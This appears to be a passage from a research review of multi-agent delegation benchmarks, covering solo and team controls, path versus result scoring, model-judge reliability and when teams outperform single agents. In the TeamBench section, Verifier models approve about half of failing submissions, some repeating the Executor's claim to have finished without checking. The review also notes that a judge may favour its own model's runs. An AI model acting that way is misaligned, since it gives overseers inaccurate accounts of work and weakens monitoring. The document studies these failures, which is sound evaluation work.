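Solo runs would be especially useful here because so many agents share tools. In the task that aligns HR and IT procedures, only the last of the three stages seems to require delegation, judging by the agents' permissions. If so, the knowledge base specialist and the IT service desk should finish their stages without delegation tools, while the HR specialist should get stuck on customer case 27.

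To test whether one agent could solve the task alone, the evaluator would have to grade solo runs on the final records and ignore who made the changes. Under the usual scoring, a stage passes only if every agent in the reference trajectory does its part, and that trajectory includes the scripted delegations. An agent working alone would therefore fail even if it left every record exactly as required.

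A full-access run needs the same scoring and some extra preparation. The single agent would need every role's tools and identity tokens, including those for sending email as Olivia Chen. For approval tasks, it would also have to write the finance, legal and procurement decisions itself. The run would test whether a model can do all the underlying work, which would make a low team score easier to interpret. At present, a low score could come from poor delegation or from long and fiddly tasks.

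### MAC-Bench and AgentWorld

MAC-Bench, from November 2026, gives unusually good evidence that its tasks are solvable. Chen and colleagues produced a reference solution for each of the 48 tasks, and the grader accepted all of them. The grader also rejected all 48 starting states, so no agent can pass by doing nothing.

They also tested the grader on six results for each of twelve of the tasks: the reference solution, a different valid solution, a repaired solution and three kinds of faulty work. The grader accepted all 36 correct results and rejected all 36 faulty ones.

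This work uncovered errors that would have invalidated a solo test. In a health-screening task, the grader required a refunded payment to have the status "confirmed", but the application correctly marked it as refunded. Every agent would have failed that check, whether alone or in a team. A builder who had run only the restricted test could have taken those failures as proof that the task needed several agents.

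Chen and colleagues also ran a single agent with the same tools as the teams, in effect a full-access solo run. The single agent completed three of the 48 tasks with DeepSeek-Flash, and no team completed more than three with either of the models tested. Those three tasks evidently don't need a second agent. The single agent's failures on the other 45 aren't evidence that those tasks do, partly because 34 of its runs stopped at the token limit.

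A restricted run would make little sense in MAC-Bench, which doesn't divide the tools between agents and explicitly allows one agent to take on several branches of a task.

AgentWorld, by contrast, claims that its tasks need several agents. Shu and colleagues told task writers that no single agent should be able to succeed alone. They tested each task with two language models and revised it until the only remaining failures were the agents' own mistakes. An annotator also read a sample of ten from the 100 variants written by a model and judged that all ten still needed several agents.

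They then compared the team with several simpler arrangements, using Gemini 3 Flash:

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random actions, no language model | 5.7% |
| Team without communication | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Team | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that sees all messages | 60.0% |

The team's 52.0% comes from all 100 tasks, but the percentages for the simpler arrangements are consistent with a set of 35. The single agent's 28.6%, for example, equals 10 tasks out of 35. Shu and colleagues used a 35-task subset for other experiments, and the team scored 54.3% on it. That score is probably the fairer one to compare with the simpler arrangements, though using it changes the comparison little.

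They take the single agent's low score as confirmation that the tasks require several agents. But a low score is ambiguous in a full-access run like this one. The single agent had all the skills and items, so it didn't fail for lack of either. It may have run out of time if it kept to the usual limit of one action per round. Its ten successes don't refute the claim that the tasks require several agents, because no agent in the normal game has everyone's skills.

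The evaluation lacks a test in which each character plays alone with only its own skills and items. In the smallest printed task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. The lumberjack has the axe, the woodworker can turn logs into sticks, and the wizard starts with the only bead. As the task is described, none of them can make the staff alone. But a large game world may offer other ways to find a bead or learn a skill, and solo runs would show whether an agent can use them.

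Random actions completed about two of the 35 tasks, so those tasks can't require much coordination. Teams that couldn't communicate completed about eight. Those tasks don't require communication, but they may still need several agents, because team members could hand items to one another.

### A checking procedure

A builder can combine these methods in the following order, which puts the cheapest checks first:

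1. Run a reference solution using only the team's own permissions and delegation tools. The grader should accept the result and reject the untouched starting state.
2. Count the forced delegations with each agent in turn as the starting agent. If the count is zero for any of them, redesign the task before paying for model runs.
3. Search everything an agent can read for the facts it is supposed to lack. Then write versions of the task that look the same to that agent but have different answers.
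4. Run one agent with full access, the team's total budget and clear instructions. If it fails, look for errors in the task and the grader, or try a stronger model.
5. Run each agent alone without its delegation tools, using the same model and budget. Tell it to reach the goal by any permitted means, and grade only the final result. Choose the number of runs in advance, and read the log of every success.
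6. Run the team with the necessary facts and requests sent automatically, to check that its members can finish the job when communication works.
7. Test the selected tasks again with new random seeds, and remove any that no longer meet the limits.
8. Publish both solo scores for every task, with the model and the date. Repeat the solo runs when a stronger model comes out.

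## How are delegated tasks scored, and what do low scores show?

An evaluator can grade a solo run from the final records alone, because only one agent could have changed them. In a team run, the evaluator may also want to know whether each agent did its part. EntCollabBench therefore gives each agent a separate verdict and combines the verdicts into scores for stages and tasks.

### From agent verdicts to task scores

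When a stage ends, a language model judges each agent that has steps in the stage's ground-truth fragment. The model receives the steps the agent should have taken, the log of what the agent did, and the changes to the databases during the stage. It can accept an equivalent method or a different order of steps, but it must fail the agent if a key action is missing or if the agent's tool arguments contradict the database changes. For an approval agent, the model compares the decision, the cited rules and any flags for missing information with the answers a program has computed.

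Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every agent, and the majority decides. A stage passes only if every agent in its fragment passes, and if one stage fails, all later stages fail too. For example, in the third stage of the HR and IT task, the HR specialist may do all its own work and send customer support a complete request. If the customer-support agent then sets case 27 to medium priority instead of high, that agent fails, so the stage and the task fail too.

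Yu and colleagues define three pass rates:

- The agent pass rate is the share of agent verdicts that are passes.
- The stage pass rate is the share of stages in which every agent passes.
- The task pass rate is the share of tasks in which every stage passes.

Suppose a task has three stages with two agents each. Both agents pass in stage 1, one fails in stage 2, and stage 3 never runs. The stage pass rate is 1/3 and the task pass rate is 0. The agent pass rate is 3/4 if the skipped agents are left out, and 3/6 if they count as failures. The published percentages suggest that skipped agents are left out. On staged tasks, the collaboration specialist's percentage is consistent with 31 pass/fail verdicts for GPT-5.4 but only 20 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which more often failed before reaching that agent's stage. Agent pass rates on staged tasks therefore don't cover the same work for every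 model.

To check the judges, Yu and colleagues compared the majority vote with human annotations. The two agreed in 48 of 50 cases for runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 49 of 50 for runs by Qwen3.5-122B. With samples this small, the true agreement for the Gemini runs could be from about 86% to 99%. High agreement shows only that the models apply the scoring rule much as people do. If the rule is too strict, both will make the same mistakes.

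All three judges are among the twelve models tested, so a judge might favour runs by its own model, although the other two can outvote it. *AgentCollabBench* never uses a model under test as the judge.

### The results from May 2026

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest overall score, 62.00% of the 300 tasks. These are the results for the five best models, in per cent:

| Model | All tasks | Workflows, one instruction | Staged workflows: stages | Staged workflows: tasks | Approvals, one instruction | Staged approvals: tasks |
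|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.00 | 61.25 | 78.33 | 50.00 | 78.75 | 25.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.33 | 52.50 | 70.00 | 45.00 | 80.00 | 30.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.67 | 42.50 | 69.17 | 50.00 | 78.75 | 35.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.67 | 41.88 | 63.33 | 45.00 | 63.75 | 35.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.33 | 40.62 | 41.67 | 5.00 | 67.50 | 30.00 |

The staged columns cover few tasks. There are only 20 staged approvals, so the ten-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a difference of two tasks. GPT-5-mini, a much weaker model, has the best score on staged approvals, at 40%. However, GPT-5.4's 5% on staged workflows is too low to be chance, since the other four models in the table completed 45% or 50% of the same 40 tasks.

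The table describes the models of spring 2026. The developers of all five have since released newer models, which might do much better.

### Why agents score higher than tasks

Individual agents in these runs passed far more often than whole tasks did. Yu and colleagues infer that the main bottleneck is coordination between agents rather than tool use. But a task passes only if every agent in it passes, and this rule produces such a gap whatever causes the failures.

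The published percentages for each role imply 640 verdicts on the eight agents outside the approval centre, or about four for each of the 160 single-instruction workflows. If the verdicts are independent, a model that passes a share p of them should complete about p⁴ of the tasks.

| Model | Agent verdicts passed (p) | Expected task pass rate (p⁴) | Actual task pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.6% | 61.6% | 61.25% |
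| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.0% | 42.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7% | 40.3% | 40.62% |

For two of the three models, multiplying the agents' individual success rates is enough to account for the gap. Four agents working independently would show the same pattern if each failed 11% of the time. Some of these failures could still be delegation failures, because an agent that never receives its request is also marked as failing. The gap therefore can't be used to tell which kind of failure is more common.

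### Where staged tasks fail

Staged tasks show when a team fails, if not why. Yu and colleagues measure this with prefix accuracy, the share of three-stage tasks in which the first i stages are all correct. Call it A_i. Dividing each value by the one before it gives the pass rate of a stage among the tasks that reached it:

c_i = A_i / A_(i−1), with A_0 = 100%.

| Stage | Workflows: prefix accuracy | Workflows: pass rate if reached | Approvals: prefix accuracy | Approvals: pass rate if reached |
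|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 79.4% | 30.1% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 39.9% | 22.3% | 74.1% |

The second stage of a workflow was no harder than the first for the teams that reached it, but the third stopped 60% of them. In approvals, the second stage was the hardest, and teams that got past it usually finished.

These figures combine several models, and weak models drop out early, so stronger models account for more of the attempts at stage 3. That may explain part of the recovery in approvals, and it makes the sharp drop in workflows more striking. The last stage of a workflow usually contains the emails and meetings. In both three-stage workflows printed in full, it also contains the only forced delegation, so a low pass rate there could come from the emails and meetings or from the delegation.

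The stage pass rate is easy to misread for a related reason. A failed stage fails everything after it, so stage i can pass only if all the stages before it passed. The share of tasks that pass stage i is therefore A_i, and for three-stage tasks

stage pass rate = (A_1 + A_2 + A_3) / 3.

For workflows, this gives (77.3 + 61.4 + 24.5) / 3 = 54.4%. The published stage pass rates average 54.5%, excluding Qwen3.5-9B, which passed no workflow stages.

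The stage pass rate is an average of prefix accuracies, so it mostly reflects how far a team gets before its first failure, though Yu and colleagues describe it as a measure of local collaboration. A stage that no agent attempted lowers the rate as much as a stage that went wrong.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each completed 20 of the 40 staged workflows, but DeepSeek passed 94 of the 120 stages and Claude passed 83, a difference of nine percentage points. Twenty of DeepSeek's passes were third stages, which leaves 74 in the first two. At most 40 of those were first stages, so at least 34 tasks passed the second stage. At most 37 did, because no more tasks can pass the second stage than the first. DeepSeek therefore passed between 54% and 59% of the third stages it reached after passing the first two. The same calculation gives between 65% and 87% for Claude. DeepSeek's higher stage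 pass rate came from its reliability in the first two stages, and the rate alone doesn't show that Claude was better at finishing.

### Should the score depend on the path or the result?

A judge in EntCollabBench can fail a run even when every record is correct. For example, if an HR specialist agent books a meeting itself, as its prompt encourages, the calendar is correct but the agent has skipped the scripted call to the collaboration specialist. Judges failed agents for leaving out such calls.

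A benchmark can score delegated tasks by path, comparing the agents' steps with the reference trajectory, or by result, checking only the final records, messages and decisions. Yu and colleagues say workflow tasks are evaluated by final system state, but their judges consider both path and result.

A good result can hide a broken process, which is one reason to examine the steps agents took. *AgentCollabBench* opens with an example in which three agents prepare software for release. The first passes on the name of a verified container image (a packaged copy of the software). The second, working from other information, specifies a different image. The third writes a valid release file that names the wrong image, and the file passes every check of the outcome. Companies also care who does certain things, such as approving a payment. If the requester approves it instead of a colleague, the balance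 is the same, and the breach appears only in the log of who acted.

But the release file passed because nobody checked which image it contained. A stricter check of the result would have caught the error without examining the path the agents took. In general, if a delegation is forced, skipping it leaves some required change undone, and a thorough check of the records will find the gap. Comparing the run with a scripted path adds failures mainly where the agents could have reached the result another way, and those failures are the hardest to defend.

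Path scoring also becomes less fair as models improve. A reference trajectory comes from a template and records one correct route. A stronger model is more likely to find a shorter one, such as making a single request to a colleague instead of three. The judges are allowed to accept equivalent methods, but they can easily count a missing call to a named colleague as a missing action.

Scoring the result is the better default for EntCollabBench's workflows. If a rule requires a particular person to act, the builder can make that part of the result, for example by requiring the record to show who approved a payment or the email to come from a particular sender. The harness can still count delegations and report them next to the score. Scoring this way would separate teams that failed from teams that succeeded in an unexpected way, which the current verdicts group together.

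### How far can evaluators trust model judges?

TeamBench offers a test of model judgment, because a fixed script grades every submission after the Verifier has given its own verdict. Kim and colleagues assigned three models to the three roles in all 27 possible combinations. They ran each combination on 25 tasks with three seeds, which made 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of these, the Verifier gave a valid verdict:

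| | Script passed the work | Script failed the work |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approved | 285 | 384 |
| Verifier rejected | 20 | 394 |

Verifiers approved 384 of the 778 failing submissions (49.4%) and rejected only 6.6% of the passing ones. More than half of the 669 submissions they approved had failed. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of failing submissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60%, and Gemini 3 Flash approved 77%.

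The other 942 runs produced no valid verdict because of timeouts, software errors or Verifiers that never finished. If each of these counts as a failing submission that the Verifier rejected, the rate of wrong approvals falls to 384 / 1,720, or 22.3%. That assumption is generous, because a missing verdict is not the same as a careful rejection.

Kim and colleagues read the 384 wrong approvals and found that some Verifiers never opened the Executor's evidence, while others repeated its claim to have finished. Conditions were also difficult because Verifiers could not run tests and had to rely on the Executor's logs. In a small study with people in the same roles, the Verifiers approved all eleven team submissions. None of the submissions passed every check when Kim and colleagues graded them later, though their setup could not fully reproduce one of the tests.

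A poor Verifier can be worse than none. In a set of 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. On one Django bug, the Verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the Executor broke a working test by adding it.

Kim and colleagues warn that benchmarks that use a model as judge may show the same leniency. They asked three models to label 285 runs as pass or fail. When the models could see the script's verdict, their agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the verdict was hidden, agreement fell to 0.07, and Gemini 3 Flash passed 53% of the runs, compared with the script's 14%.

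The judges in EntCollabBench have an easier task because they receive the correct steps and a list of database changes. They mostly compare these two records rather than decide whether a piece of software works. They are also stronger models, and their judgments agreed closely with people's, so TeamBench's 49.4% should not be used to estimate their error rate.

A judge's rate of agreement with people mixes wrong approvals with wrong rejections, so a judge that approves too easily can still agree with people on most runs if most runs are good. To measure wrong approvals separately, a builder could take correct runs, damage each in one way, such as by changing a priority or deleting a recipient, and count how many the judges approve. Much of the judging in EntCollabBench doesn't need a model. A short program can check that case 27 has high priority and belongs to user 795. Models are more useful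 for free text, such as checking whether an email contains the request it was supposed to make.

### How much of the failure comes from delegation?

Even with perfect judges, a score of 62% doesn't show what went wrong in the other 38%. Yu and colleagues call delegation failures a central source of errors and describe three kinds.

In some runs, an agent never delegates. In one, Qwen3.5-122B sent the required email and created the meeting, then tried to update an HR article itself. It lacked the tool to do this and never asked the colleague who had it. In other runs, an agent delegates but leaves out something its colleague needs, as with the missing article text, or delegates too early, as with the branch that did not exist yet.

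Yu and colleagues give examples of each kind but no counts, so their analysis doesn't show how many of the failures involved delegation. The first kind also includes calls that are in the reference trajectory but may not be necessary for the task, so some of those failures may come from path scoring.

Their most useful evidence concerns the knowledge base specialist, the weakest of the eight agents outside the approval centre. Its pass rate depends on which agent starts the task:

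| Starting agent | Knowledge base specialist's passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base specialist | 163 of 253 | 64.4% |
| IT change engineer | 78 of 143 | 54.5% |
| Collaboration specialist | 37 of 76 | 48.7% |
| Customer-support agent | 114 of 241 | 47.3% |
| IT service desk | 98 of 209 | 46.9% |
| HR specialist | 64 of 186 | 34.4% |

When another agent starts the task, the knowledge base specialist passes 391 of 855 times, or 45.7%. That is about 19 points lower than when it starts the task itself, which is consistent with requests arriving late, incomplete or not at all. The specialist gets a fail even when no other agent called it, so its low score can reflect another agent's mistake.

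In the table, the specialist fails 54% of the time when it is further down the chain. If its work were equally hard in every case, it would fail about 36% of the time even when given the instruction directly, so delegation would account for about a third of those failures and the work itself for the rest. That assumption is doubtful, because tasks that start with HR differ from tasks that start with IT, and the specialist may have more to do when it starts. Settling the question would require running the same work with different starting agents.

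### Information that arrives but goes unused

A delegation can also fail after the message arrives. Kim and colleagues measured what share of the critical words and values in each specification appeared later in 792 TeamBench runs on 15 tasks. The Planner's messages contained 79% of them on average, while the Executor's tool calls and their outputs contained 24%.

Most of the loss therefore seems to happen after the Planner has sent its message. But the 24% is a lower bound, because an Executor can act on a detail without repeating it. If the specification asks for a timeout of 30 seconds and the Executor writes 30000 milliseconds, it has used the information but the exact match fails. In HiddenBench, by contrast, groups failed mainly because agents didn't share their facts.

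*AgentCollabBench* uses exact matching on strings that agents have less reason to rewrite. The harness gives one agent an identifier such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5 and records how far the identifier travels through the team. If it reaches the second of four layers, the score is 50%. Average scores over 232 tasks ranged from 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94.0% for Qwen3.5-35B. All four models tested were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may lose identifiers less often.

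The layout of the team mattered about as much as the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, almost all identifiers survived when agents could write to one another directly. On average, 78% survived in branching layouts and 50% in layouts where one agent had to merge messages from several others. Each step in a merging layout lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as a step in a simple chain, depending on the model. An agent that combines several reports tends to drop what only one of them mentions. However, each task was written for its own layout, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

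On the simplest level of Silo-Bench, where agents combine their data into one answer, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness but succeeded in only 62.0% of runs. Partial correctness on this level is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the right one, while success requires every agent to be exactly right. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 26-point gap as a failure to reason about information the agents already had, and argue that agents exchange information well but use it poorly. But a failure to communicate could also produce a gap. If nine agents out of ten have the answer and nobody tells the tenth, partial correctness is 90% and the run fails.

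Their reading of the logs is better evidence. They examined about 300 runs, roughly half of them failures, and found 86 in which an agent had received all the data but still computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 112 runs, agents answered too soon. For example, one agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 others. In 90 runs, the agents never agreed. Some runs belong to more than one of these groups, but using the information was clearly a separate problem.

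### Errors that have nothing to do with delegation

Many of EntCollabBench's failures would have happened even if the same agent had been working alone. In one, GPT-5.4 failed to arrange a meeting because it used Alice's email address instead of the calendar's identifier. GPT-5.4's collaboration specialist passed only 10 of 31 times (32%) in staged workflows, and mistakes like this often caused the failures. The same role passed 84% of the time in workflows with one instruction, so the model was able to send emails and arrange meetings. The staged workflows probably required it to get more details right at once.

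In one run, a more damaging mistake began when an agent searched for incident INC_051 with a tool that takes a different kind of number. The agent found nothing and created a new incident, INC_101. Other agents then updated the HR case, sent the emails and linked the article, all for the wrong incident, so successful delegation spread the error. Other models made the same kind of mistake with other incidents.

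Other agents chose the right tool but entered a wrong value. For example, they linked an article to a case as "suggested" when the task said "applied", or left a checklist task as a draft. MiMo-V2-Flash delegated one legal review correctly, but the legal agent then read the same policy file 500 times, using about 104 million tokens, and ran out of context before reaching a decision.

Some errors look like delegation failures in the log but have another cause. In one approval task, MiniMax-M2.7 named the right two colleagues and wrote requests to them, but as ordinary text rather than as tool calls, so the harness sent nothing. A count of omitted delegations would include this run, although the model's only error was the format of the requests.

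### Controls that would separate the causes

An evaluator can estimate how much each cause contributes to a low score by replacing one part of the team's work at a time and measuring how much the score rises.

| Run | What the evaluator supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual team | Nothing | Everything |
| Prepared requests | A complete request to each colleague, sent at the right moment | The agents' own work on the records |
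| Scripted colleagues | A program that does a colleague's steps correctly if the request contains the needed details | The starting agent's own work and its delegations |
| Full-access solo run | All tools and information, in one agent | The work itself, and the strain of doing all of it in one run |

Suppose a team completes 50% of its tasks, or 55% when it is given prepared requests. Better delegation would then add only five points, so the model's main weakness is the work on the records. If prepared requests raise the score to 90%, the main weakness is delegation. Every run needs to be scored by its result, because scoring that required a delegation call would fail an agent that received a prepared request and had no need to make one.

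The solo run already changes the picture in Silo-Bench, where Zhang and colleagues gave one agent all the data. They express the cost of coordination as 1 − (team success / solo success). With GPT-OSS-120B, the results included these:

| Task level and team size | Solo success | Team success | Cost of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining data, 2 agents | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15.2% |
| Combining data, 100 agents | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
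| Rearranging all data, 2 agents | 80.0% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| Rearranging all data, 50 agents | 26.7% | 0% | 100% |

The input grows with the team, so the solo agent in the second row has fifty times as much data as the one in the first. A team of 100 succeeds 10% of the time, but one agent with all the data succeeds only 20% of the time, so most of the team's low score comes from the amount of data. When two agents rearrange data, the team does half as well as a solo agent, which does well, so the team's lower score comes from poor coordination.

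In the maze task, the run in which Davidson and colleagues gave one agent both partial maps is a control of the same kind.

EntCollabBench has no such runs yet. For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) is a rough guide to the single-agent part of the work. It is an independent leaderboard for the office benchmark that influenced EntCollabBench's tools and seed database. A model that does badly there will probably struggle in EntCollabBench however well it delegates. But the tasks and scoring differ, so subtracting one score from the other would not measure how much delegation lowers performance.

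## Should a benchmark force delegation or let agents choose?

In the Northfield task, the HR agent has to delegate because it cannot open customer records. A builder could instead give it access to both systems and keep the customer-support agent available, so that the HR agent has to decide whether asking for help is worthwhile. Forced delegation tests whether an agent can hand over work well, and making delegation optional also tests whether it can tell when to do so.

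### The case for forcing it

Customer-support staff at a company normally cannot open personnel files, which protects employees' privacy and limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen password. The same reasons for limiting access apply to an AI agent, however capable it is. Davidson and colleagues expect future systems to combine agents with different information, privileges and tools, so even a very capable agent will sometimes need another agent to act for it.

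When delegation is optional, agents may also delegate too rarely for us to study it. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents call other models while working on tasks from existing single-agent benchmarks. One of these, τ-bench, consists of customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Agents made only 89 calls in 7,260 runs of its tasks, so their scores are almost no evidence of how well they delegate. The Overcooked layouts in which one player can cook everything have the same weakness.

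### The case against

A benchmark can make easy work hard by withholding access. If every real HR agent could edit customer records, a benchmark that removed this access would measure how well agents cope with a restriction that no employer would impose. A company with that problem would change the permissions rather than look for a model that delegates better.

This objection is stronger for some restrictions than for others. Many companies keep HR staff out of customer records and stop programmers from approving their own code, so the objection is weak when a benchmark restricts agents in the same ways. It is stronger against hiding the full specification from TeamBench's Executor, since a software team would normally show its programmer what to build. In Kim and colleagues' survey of people who had worked in TeamBench's roles, 14 of 32 responses listed information missing across roles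 as a cause of failure. Only time pressure was listed more often, in 17 responses. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how TeamBench splits information between roles. The maze task is even more artificial, but that matters less because it is designed to isolate communication, not to imitate a workplace.

Tasks that force delegation also cannot show whether an agent delegates too much. If every task needs a colleague, an agent that always calls one appears to have good judgement. In practice, every call takes time and tokens, and the colleague may misunderstand the request, so a good delegator also needs to know when to do the work itself.

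### Ten peers to choose from

Gao and colleagues use 11 models from seven developers. Each model takes a turn as the main agent and can send part of a task to any of the other ten. The chosen peer sees the written request and its own instructions, but not the earlier conversation. Besides τ-bench, the tasks come from GAIA, which consists of questions that require research, and BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. The main agent can make up to ten calls per task, but it doesn't have to make any.

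In the baseline condition, the main agent knows only the peers' names. Four other conditions add information about their strengths. To judge the agent's choices, Gao and colleagues identify the skill it was mainly using before each call and check whether it chose the peer with the best record on that skill:

| Information about peers | Delegations scored | Best peer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
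| Profiles that one person compiled from public sources | 227 | 7.5% |
| Statistics from the peers' earlier runs | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two other language models | 233 | 15.5% |
| The same statistics, but only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

In the three middle conditions, the agent's instructions include a description of each peer. In the last condition, the agent has to look up the statistics.

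Average success did not differ significantly from the baseline in any condition, and the largest difference on any of the three benchmarks was 2.3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should measure which peer an agent chooses as well as the final result, because the result alone would not show differences in that choice.

When agents could look up the statistics, the share of good choices rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but the number fell from 48 out of 339 to about 36 out of 122. They made far fewer bad choices, which saves money, but without more good ones there is little reason to expect them to complete more tasks.

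Delegation was also too rare to have much effect on the average. In the baseline condition, agents made 0.02 calls per task on τ-bench, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.41 on GAIA. The instructions encouraged this restraint by telling every agent to prefer fewer tool calls and, in the four informed conditions, not to delegate unless the gain exceeded the cost.

Some models did respond to the information. Gemini 3 Flash's score on GAIA rose from 40.6% to 57.1% when it could look up the statistics, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 4.5 points. Gao and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance may explain part of these changes.

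Letting agents choose whom to delegate to can reveal biases that would not show up if only one colleague could complete the task. GPT-5.5 chose the other OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as it would have by choosing at random, although this figure covers only 52 delegations.

### How much could perfect delegation add?

Gao and colleagues estimate how well agents could have done if they had delegated perfectly. They call this the counterfactual ceiling and compute it from the baseline runs:

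1. A program labels the steps of the main agent's run with one of seven skills, such as finding information or doing calculations. The most common label becomes the task's main skill.
2. The program finds the peer with the highest pass rate on that skill in a separate set of tasks, which makes up a fifth of the total.
3. It assumes that the main agent hands the entire task to this peer, and that the peer succeeds at its earlier rate. If that rate was 80%, the task counts as 0.8 of a success.

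Averaged over the 11 models, the results are:

| Benchmark | Actual success | Ceiling | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 41% | 68% | 27 points |
| τ-bench | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| BFCL | 54% | 85% | 31 points |

The calculation assumes that the request loses no important context. Gao and colleagues also try a pessimistic version in which the peer reaches only 70% of its earlier pass rate. The gains then fall to 15, 6 and 19 points.

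Choosing the best of ten peers from a small sample also inflates the estimate. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate for following a company's policies, for example, comes from just 11 cases. If ten peers each had a true pass rate of 70% and attempted 11 cases, the highest observed pass rate would average about 90%. But real tasks have several steps, and Gao and colleagues point out that choosing a different peer for each step could raise the ceiling.

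Much of the possible gain comes from replacing a weak model with a strong one. On GAIA, the estimate for MiniMax-M2.5 rises from 17% to 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored 93% in the baseline and had almost nothing to gain. Its score is also far above the average ceiling of 68%, so a user would do better to start with Gemini than to give the average main agent perfect delegation of this kind. The ceiling therefore mostly measures the value of picking the right model for a task and provides little evidence about combining the work of several agents.

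### Testing the decision itself

A better test of judgement would include tasks on which the agent should delegate and tasks on which it should not. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework of this kind for search. The agent delegates to a search tool rather than to a second agent, but the decision is similar. The paper defines delegation intelligence as the ability to judge when and how to search, which sources to trust and which line of reasoning to follow.

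They start with real documents and write each question from them, so they know in advance which documents contain the answer. They then keep a question only if strong models fail when given the question alone and a model succeeds when also given the right documents. These two filters are much like the restricted and full-access solo runs.

Yao and colleagues can then vary the documents that a model receives and whether it can search. The model should answer if it has all the evidence and search if some is missing. The researchers found that some models answered too early, while others searched a great deal but failed to find or combine what they needed.

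They also test whether models check the information they get back. If a question asks about the 2018 edition of a standard, for example, the documents may include a convincing description of the 2006 edition. An agent faces the same problem when another agent replies with an outdated or mistaken answer.

A builder could apply this design to delegation between agents by writing two versions of each task. In one version of the Northfield task, the HR agent would lack access to customer records. In the other, it would have access, so calling customer support would be wasteful. The score could be the share of necessary delegations the agent makes minus the share of tasks on which it delegates needlessly.

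Suppose agent A delegates on 90% of the tasks that need it and 70% of those that don't, while agent B delegates on 80% and 10%. If the score is the difference between the two rates, A scores 20 points and B scores 70. A benchmark made up only of tasks that force delegation would rank A higher, because it would measure only the first rate.

### When do teams help?

To write tasks that leave delegation optional, a builder needs to know where a team is likely to do better than one agent. Kim and colleagues studied this in TeamBench, using Gemini 3 Flash throughout. They sorted 155 tasks into five equal groups by the solo agent's score. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent in the lowest group and 8.8 points higher in the next, but 6.8 to 10.1 points lower in the other three. Across all the tasks, the team's gain was 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant.

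Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the Verifier's mistakes. When an Executor is already close to a correct solution, an unnecessary correction is more likely to do harm than good. This explanation is plausible, but their method exaggerates the pattern, because luck in the solo run affects both the grouping and the team's advantage. Using one solo run for the grouping and a second for the comparison with the team would remove this effect.

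On the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than solo, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6 points higher. These gains are poor evidence that teamwork helped, because both models improved on their solo scores by at least as much when they worked alone without the specification.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same first author, compares teams and single agents more widely. It tests a single agent and four kinds of team on six existing benchmarks. In the simplest team, agents work separately and a final step combines their answers. In the others, agents talk directly to one another, work under a central coordinator, or do both. The study covers 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, and keeps the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same.

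The results depended heavily on the task. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into fairly separate questions. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on planning how to craft items in Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% to 54% would be an 80% gain.

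Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute the losses partly to the fixed budget. A team has to divide it among its members and use some of it for messages, which leaves less for the work. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. By their measure, teams of separate agents multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the work.

They also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that predictions of whether teams would help, based on this threshold, were correct in 94% of validation cases on two benchmarks. It presents the threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal law. That caution is sensible because their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation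 in performance, although it picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out test cases.

A team can also lose to a single agent because the team is poorly designed, so the task may still suit a better team. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested systems that design teams automatically. These usually did worse than one model that answered five times and took a majority vote, even though they cost up to ten times as much. On the paper's own financial task, which was written to divide neatly, a team designed by experts did better than the automatically designed ones.

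None of this settles whether a benchmark should force delegation. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, the single agent had the same tools as the team, so it could always attempt the whole job. The 45% threshold helps a user decide whether to add agents in that situation. It doesn't apply to the HR agent, which cannot edit the Northfield record no matter how often it succeeds at other work.

### Two programmers and one codebase

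*CooperBench* assigns two coding agents one feature each and tests whether their changes work when combined. The agents can't freely choose whether to work together, but the benchmark doesn't force them to delegate. One agent could write both features, so the tasks test cooperation without requiring it.

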